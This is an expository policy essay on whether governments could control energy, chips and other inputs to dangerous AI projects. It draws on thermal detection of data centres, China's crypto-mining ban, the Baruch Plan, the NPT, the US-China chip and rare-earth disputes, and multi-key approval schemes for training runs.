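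Thermal images revealed a more recent discrepancy in Memphis, Tennessee, where Elon Musk's company xAI was running an AI data centre partly on gas turbines. The city's mayor had said that only 15 of the 35 turbines were in use. In April 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, a campaigning group, published aerial thermal images in which 33 appeared to be giving off heat. The images let outsiders check an official statement about a known site without going inside.

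Inspectors can't tell from heat alone what a building uses its energy for. In May 2021 police in the English West Midlands raided an industrial unit that looked like a cannabis farm, partly because a drone had detected a lot of heat. They found about 100 computers mining bitcoin with stolen electricity. Inspectors looking for AI data centres could mistake cryptocurrency mines for them, because both draw steady power day and night. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 137 such mines in the United States, with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts.

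### China's ban on cryptocurrency mining

Bitcoin miners run machines that race to earn new coins by making enormous numbers of guesses. Electricity is their main running cost, and the machines work almost anywhere that has power and an internet connection. In May 2021 the Chinese government called for a crackdown on mining, and several provinces ordered mines to close in June. That September the national government tightened the ban and declared all cryptocurrency transactions illegal.

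Researchers at the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance tracked the effect by estimating each country's share of the world's mining. Miners usually join pools, which combine their machines and share the rewards, and a pool can see the internet address of every miner that connects. Several pools gave the researchers their totals by location, which they used for the estimates.

| Month | China | United States |
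|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | 76% | 4% |
| April 2021 | 46% | 17% |
| August 2021 | 0% | 35% |
| January 2022 | 21% | 38% |

China's measured share of mining was zero in July and August, then jumped to 22 percent in September. Cambridge put Chinese mining that month at about 30 × 10¹⁸ guesses a second. The best machines then on sale made about 10¹⁴ guesses a second and drew 3 kilowatts, so mining at that rate required at least 300,000 machines and 900 megawatts. Nobody could have secretly installed that many machines in a month. Cambridge concluded that many miners had never stopped. These miners had probably routed their connections through other countries during the summer, then become less careful.

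The figure of zero was therefore wrong, and the other shares are uncertain too. The pools that supplied data covered only about a third to a half of the world's mining and may not have been typical. Cambridge also warned that its shares for Germany and Ireland were probably too high, since it knew of no large mines there. Hashrate Index, an industry data service, later estimated that China's share was around 14 percent in October 2025.

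The ban shut down or drove out a lot of Chinese mining. Total mining worldwide fell by 38 percent in June 2021, which fits most Chinese mines closing far better than miners just changing their internet addresses. But the ban restrained worldwide mining for only about six months. The total was back at its earlier level by about the end of the year, because miners had shipped machines to the United States, Kazakhstan and elsewhere or bought new ones.

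China's ban on cryptocurrency mining is even more discouraging as a test of denying power within one country. The Chinese state owns the main grid companies and has a very large police force, yet it failed to cut off 900 megawatts of mining. That much power would have been obvious at a single site, but it was spread over many small ones and made up about a tenth of a percent of China's electricity. Some local officials may also have ignored the mining because miners bought power that nobody else wanted. An AI developer would probably find it harder to hide, because the chips in a training run must keep exchanging results, whereas mining machines work independently.

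### Revealing and denying

An input can reveal an activity without being any use for denying it. Let R be the amount a project requires, B the amount its owner can get without the controllers' consent, and D the smallest use at one site that others can detect. Then

denial works only if B < R,

the input reveals the project only if R > D.

For a 1-gigawatt data centre in the United States, B is the average output of the American grid, about 500 gigawatts. This is 500 times R, so denial from outside is hopeless. D is about 10 megawatts, or a hundredth of R, so the site is easy to detect. Makers of leading-edge chips can withhold them, but stored chips are hard to detect because they give off no heat until somebody turns them on. Controllers who restrict chips can therefore monitor energy use to look for the ones they have missed.

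Energy can also help stop a project once it is found. Koopmanschap and Barten note that an operator can cut the power to every chip in a facility from a single point. If the owner is a hostile state, other governments could attack the site's transformers, and the long wait for replacements would help the controllers. This advantage disappears as better algorithms and chips reduce R. A project that shrinks from 1 gigawatt to 5 megawatts falls below the detection limit, and denying it power becomes even harder.

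### When projects need far more energy

The objections to controlling energy are much weaker for a project that needs 100 gigawatts. That is a fifth of average American generation, too much for any government to take quietly from other customers. Generating it with turbines would require a year and a half of the world's entire turbine production, or more than four years of what the smaller makers can produce. At the Abu Dhabi project's ratios, a solar supply would need 520 gigawatts of panels and cover about 9,000 square kilometres, nearly the area of Cyprus. Plants on this scale take years to build, anyone with a satellite can watch the construction, and a handful of equipment makers could slow it down.

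Waste heat eventually limits growth on Earth. People now use about 20 terawatts of power, while the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. If energy from sources such as fusion reached 1 percent of that, 60 times present use, the waste heat would add about as much warming power as all the carbon dioxide people have put into the air so far. A civilization that wanted much more energy would have to put its industry in space, which would at first depend on launches from Earth.

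Solar collectors on that scale would be impossible to hide. They would need about 80 times the surface area of the Earth to capture a millionth of the Sun's output at Mercury's distance, and they would have to give off that energy again as infrared light. The physicist Freeman Dyson suggested in 1960 that astronomers could find distant civilizations by this glow. In 2015 a team reported that it had searched about 100,000 galaxies for the glow and found none in which a civilization was clearly using most of the starlight.

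Control of energy at this scale would still come too late to prevent many irreversible steps. A developer can train a dangerous AI system long before it needs 100 gigawatts, and a self-copying factory in space could start with a modest set of solar panels. Controlling energy offers a second chance to stop the project as it grows. Collectors that double in number every month would take a little over three years to go from 1 gigawatt to a millionth of the Sun's output. Controllers would have to act early in that period, while there were still few enough collectors to destroy.

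## Whether the controllers restrain themselves

The four criteria cover whether controllers could keep an input from other people, but not what the controllers do with it themselves. If one state made all the world's leading-edge chips and nobody could copy, replace or smuggle them, chips would meet all four criteria, and that state could still train any AI system it liked. A long reflection therefore also needs somebody who can stop the controllers.

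Whether anyone can restrain the controllers depends on how control is divided. A single holder, either a state or an agency, controls the input alone, so nobody can deny it the input. In a club, several states hold the input and agree to keep it from everyone else. Rival holders are states that each control a different input the activity needs, so each can stop the others by withholding its own.

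### A single holder

From 1945 to 1949, only the United States had atomic bombs. American officials promised to hold atomic energy as a "sacred trust" until there was international control, and Wu suspects that they expected other countries to believe such pledges. The United States showed some restraint by not using the bomb again after Nagasaki, even when the Soviet Union blockaded Berlin in 1948. But it kept making bombs, and it tested two at Bikini in July 1946, weeks after asking the United Nations to control them. Its stockpile grew from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 100 in 1949, according to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021).

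Other countries can't rely on a single holder's restraint, because they can do nothing if a new government abandons it. That gives them a strong reason to get the input themselves. In August 1945, the month of Hiroshima, Stalin started a crash programme to build a bomb, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Soviet archives. An international agency that owned all the uranium would also be a single holder, and its members could overrule it only if they kept some power of their own.

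### Plants spread among nations

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* planned for the possible collapse of its proposed Atomic Development Authority, or of the United Nations itself. In 1946 the main plants for making bomb material were all in the United States, so other countries could either trust American intentions or start secret programmes of their own. The report proposed that the Authority's charter require its plants and stockpiles to be spread around the world so that no nation had an advantage. A host country could choose the site within its borders and use the electricity the plants produced, but hosts would be chosen on security grounds.

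The committee thought the real protection against a host country seizing a plant was that other nations would have similar plants, so a seizure would warn them without leaving them behind. It did not expect guards to hold off the host's army. The Authority would also keep its stockpiles small and, where possible, unsuitable for bombs, so the committee estimated that a country would need a year or more after a seizure to make enough weapons to affect a war. Wu quotes one member's example, in which the ruler of "Ruritania" sends soldiers to drive out the inspectors, and the other countries go to war with conventional weapons and bomb the plant first. Baruch thought the warning might be as short as three months, and that new technology could shorten it further.

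This balance would protect nations from one another better than it would protect a ban on bombs. Every host would have what it needed to start making them, and one seizure would give the others a good reason to seize their own plants. The committee could instead have put uranium refining in one country, reactors in a second and plutonium separation in a third. A country that seized its plant would then have only one stage. But each host would have worried that another was secretly building the missing stages, and would have had no complete set of plants of its own to fall back on.

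### Why the Baruch Plan talks failed

In December 1946, ten members of the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission voted for Baruch's version of the plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan could go no further because the Soviet Union had a veto in the Security Council.

The two sides disagreed most about who should give something up first. Baruch wanted to begin with a survey of Soviet uranium, and he never specified when the United States would give up its bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because the Americans could have learned where the Soviet ore was and then abandoned the plan. Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, objected that the Soviet Union had only two cards, its secrecy about its ore and about its scientific progress, and that the United States wanted to see both before deciding whether to continue. After Wallace kept criticizing the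 policy in public, Truman asked him to resign.

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would destroy their bombs within three months of a treaty taking effect, and a system of control would follow. The United States would have had to disarm without knowing whether an agreement on control would ever follow. In July 1946 Truman wrote to Baruch that the United States should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure the rest of the world could not arm against it. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* had assured American readers that if the plan broke down during the transition, the United States would still have its plants and be in a favourable position, and Soviet officials could draw the same conclusion.

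Baruch also insisted that no country should be able to veto the punishment of a violator. The Soviet Union considered its veto essential protection in an organization where most members sided with the United States. Critics such as the columnist Walter Lippmann thought the dispute pointless, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others would have to decide whether to go to war regardless of the voting rules. Wu thinks the Americans may have missed a chance to bargain in 1947, when the Soviet Union suggested that the control agency could make some decisions by majority vote.

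Inspection was a harder problem because inspectors with enough access to reassure the Americans would also have learned where to bomb the Soviet Union. Stalin did approve a proposal for permanent international control with its own inspectors in November 1946, after a scientific adviser warned that the Soviet position looked like opposition to any verification. The Wilson Center cautions that this does not mean Stalin wanted an agreement. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his.

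The Americans had little reason to hurry. They expected their monopoly to last between five and 25 years, and they had sent so many soldiers home that they relied on the bomb to deter the Soviet army. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the talks had so many reasons to fail that better diplomacy would probably not have saved them. A future agreement might have a better chance if governments made it before any of them had the equivalent of a bomb to give up.

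### The Non-Proliferation Treaty as a club

Two decades later, governments settled for the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which set different rules for countries that already had nuclear weapons. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which means the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Every other member promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and to let inspectors check its nuclear material. In return, members have a right to peaceful nuclear technology, and all of them, including the five, promise to negotiate in good faith to end the arms race "at an early date" and to disarm.

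The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by UNODA, is far stricter for countries without nuclear weapons than for the five it recognizes as nuclear-weapon states. It sets no deadline for disarmament, does not stop the five from building more bombs, and requires inspections only in the other countries. Any member can leave on three months' notice if it thinks extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. The treaty originally ran for 25 years, but in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely, which meant that the countries without nuclear weapons gave up a chance to demand disarmament in exchange for renewal.

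The five did eventually cut their arsenals. The world had about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s and an estimated 12,187 in January 2026, according to *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) from SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. Most of the reduction came from the United States and Russia as the Cold War ended. SIPRI expects the total to start rising again, because the United States and Russia are dismantling old warheads more slowly while countries deploy new ones faster. China's arsenal is growing fastest. The last treaty limiting American and Russian weapons expired in February 2026, and a month later President Macron announced that France would make more warheads.

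Members review the treaty about every five years, and in May 2026 they failed to agree on a final document for the third time in a row. The immediate obstacle was a sentence saying that Iran could never acquire nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on it and Iran rejected it. But *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the five had already worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) says the deleted passages included a halt to producing fissile material and the principle that a permanent treaty does not mean permanent possession of nuclear weapons. The five quarrelled over almost everything else at the conference. The Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But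 U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* accuses them of intimidating the states without nuclear weapons.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, warned the five not to expect other countries to keep their promises if they did not keep their own. So far the damage has been limited. The treaty has 191 parties, and only North Korea has announced its withdrawal. Countries have withheld their consent in smaller ways. Brazil has refused the Additional Protocol, the optional agreement on wider inspections, until the nuclear-armed states make more progress on disarmament. In 2017, 122 countries voted for a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it. It is hard to say how much the broken promises matter, because a government that dislikes inspectors for other reasons can also cite those promises.

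If governments modelled a ban on powerful AI on this treaty, the club could keep building systems that it forbade others to build. That might slow the spread of the technology, but the club could still take the irreversible step. For a long reflection, the members would themselves have to accept the ban and the inspectors, and in 2026 the nuclear five were more willing to defend their privileges together than to limit them.

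### Rival holders of different inputs

Suppose a forbidden AI project needs both lithography machines, which only state A makes, and a refined mineral, which only state B can supply. Neither state can carry out the project without the other's deliveries, so each can stop the other without relying on the other's promises. This mutual veto lasts until one of them can produce the input it lacks.

Suppose that finishing the project alone is worth 100 to a state and costs the other 100. Building the missing input costs 10, and a state that is caught and stopped loses another 50. If A builds while B does not, and A has a 20 percent chance of finishing before B stops it, A can expect

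0.2 × 100 − 0.8 × 50 − 10 = −30.

If B is not building, A does better to leave things as they are, which is worth 0. But if B is secretly building, A can expect to lose 0.2 × 100 = 20 by doing nothing. If A builds too and each has an even chance of finishing first, A's potential gain and loss cancel out on average, and it loses only the 10 it spent. A's best choice therefore depends on how strongly it suspects that B is building.

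| Chance that a lone builder finishes | A gains by building if it thinks the chance that B is building is above |
|---|---|
| 10% | Never gains |
| 20% | 75% |
| 30% | 43% |
| 40% or more | 0% |

The mutual veto is therefore stable when the missing input takes a long time to build and the other side can easily see the work. As building becomes easier, a weaker suspicion is enough to start a race that neither side wanted. Inspectors in both countries would make secret building less likely to succeed and give each government less reason to suspect the other.

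Even a stable veto does not stop A and B from going ahead together, so a neutral country should ideally hold a third necessary input. The veto is also useless against a state that has already stockpiled what it needs. If one side develops its own supply of the input it lacks while the other side still depends on it, only the first side still has a veto.

### Leverage against restraint

States that can veto each other's projects can also use that power to bargain. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman describe this in their 2019 article *Weaponized Interdependence*. Many global networks run through a few hubs, and a state with legal authority over a hub, and the institutions to use that authority, can watch what passes through (the "panopticon effect") and cut others off (the "chokepoint effect"). One of their main examples is SWIFT, the Belgium-based system that banks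 use to send each other payment instructions. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States used SWIFT's records to trace terrorists' money, and in 2012 American and European pressure led SWIFT to disconnect Iranian banks.

Many of those banks rejoined SWIFT after the 2015 nuclear deal, but SWIFT suspended them again in 2018, after the United States had left the deal. Leverage works only if the holder will restore supply in return for a concession and the target believes it will stay restored. To enforce restraint, however, the holder must refuse to supply the input whatever concession it is offered, and a government known for making deals will keep getting offers.

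The two purposes conflicted when the United States restricted China's access to chips and China restricted American access to rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets.

| When | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Raised tariffs and required licences for Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market | Required licences for seven rare earths and for magnets containing them |
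| May to July 2025 | Blocked sales of chip-design software, then allowed them again and promised H20 licences | Agreed to approve more exports of rare earths |
| September and October 2025 | Extended its restrictions to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms | Announced controls on five more rare earths and on foreign goods containing small amounts of Chinese ones |
| November 2025 | Suspended the new ownership rule for a year | Suspended the October controls for a year, along with its ban on selling gallium to the United States |
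| December 2025 and January 2026 | Opened the way for sales of the faster H200 | Reportedly told customs agents not to let the H200 in |

The American government had justified its limit on the H20 chip on national security grounds. When it reversed the decision, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the reversal was part of the bargain over rare earths. China had used its control of one input to loosen American control of another. It could do so because the shortage of rare-earth magnets hurt quickly, whereas any danger from selling the chips would take years to appear. Ford closed a Chicago factory for a week in May 2025 because it lacked magnets. During a long reflection, a violator that supplied anything the controllers urgently needed could put the same pressure on them.

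The exchange offers some support for having rival holders, since both governments soon suspended their harshest measures. But the vetoes restrained only the trade war. Neither government could have stopped the other's AI projects, because American companies already had millions of chips and China could make weaker ones. Each also began building what it lacked. In July 2025 the US Defense Department agreed to become the largest shareholder in the company that runs America's main rare-earth mine. Clayton and colleagues used language models to analyse earnings calls and analysts' reports, and found that Chinese firms responded to the chip controls with more research and development.

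Controllers could reduce the conflict by giving control of the input to a body that has no part in trade negotiations and cannot lift the ban in exchange for anything else. Clayton and colleagues see the World Trade Organization and the International Monetary Fund partly in this way, as a means for powerful countries to promise not to exploit their position too aggressively. Such promises hold only while those countries are willing to keep them.

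### Whether control of computing could become permanent tyranny

Some critics think strict control of computing power could itself cause an irreversible catastrophe. Inspectors can track uranium to the power station without monitoring the people who use the electricity. But AI chips have a vast range of uses, so officials who must know what people do with them need access to businesses, laboratories and private data. Whoever allocates chips could also reward allies, deny chips to opponents and keep the best AI systems for itself. Those systems could then do much of the surveillance and policing that used to need many willing people, which might make the regime impossible to overthrow. The critics worry most about creating such powers while democracies are weakening, and some think the result could be worse than extinction because of the suffering it might involve.

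Even on the critics' assumptions, control may be worth the risk for a limited time. Suppose that there is a 10 percent chance of an irreversible AI catastrophe without control, and that control reduces this to 4 percent but adds a 0.1 percent chance of permanent tyranny each year. The combined risk reaches 10 percent after about 65 years, and after that control has added more risk than it removed. Nobody knows the real figures, but because the risk of tyranny accumulates each year, it is a stronger objection to a long reflection than to a short one.

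Defenders of control reply that a free race could also end in tyranny if the winner gets a system that no rival can resist. They can add that some controls require little surveillance. For example, if the few factories that make leading-edge chips stopped production, there would be no new chips whose use anyone had to monitor. Governments could also separate the power to stop a project from the power to carry one out, by barring the body that controls chips from training models.

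Sastry and colleagues propose several safeguards against this danger. Governments should exclude consumer devices and small-scale computing from the controls, and use verification methods that protect privacy. They should reserve controls on computing for risks they have to prevent in advance, and regularly review which chips the rules cover. Legal limits and fair procedures should keep officials from using the controls as they please.

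The exemption for small-scale computing may be hard to keep as dangerous projects need fewer chips. Officials would eventually have to extend the controls to thousands of small businesses and universities or accept that the ban no longer worked.

Sastry and colleagues also discuss a technical form of mutual veto, in which a large training run could start only after several parties approved it with digital keys. Suppose five parties hold keys, and each independently has a 10 percent chance of approving a forbidden run and a 95 percent chance of approving a harmless one.

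| Approvals needed | Forbidden run goes ahead | Harmless run goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of five | 41% | Almost 100% |
| Four of five | 0.05% | 98% |
| All five | 0.001% | 77% |

Requiring four keys blocks nearly every forbidden run without letting one party stop everyone's work. The lock would have to withstand tampering by a government that had the chips in its own buildings and years to take them apart. The key holders would also have to decide independently, because five governments that all wanted the forbidden system might approve it together.
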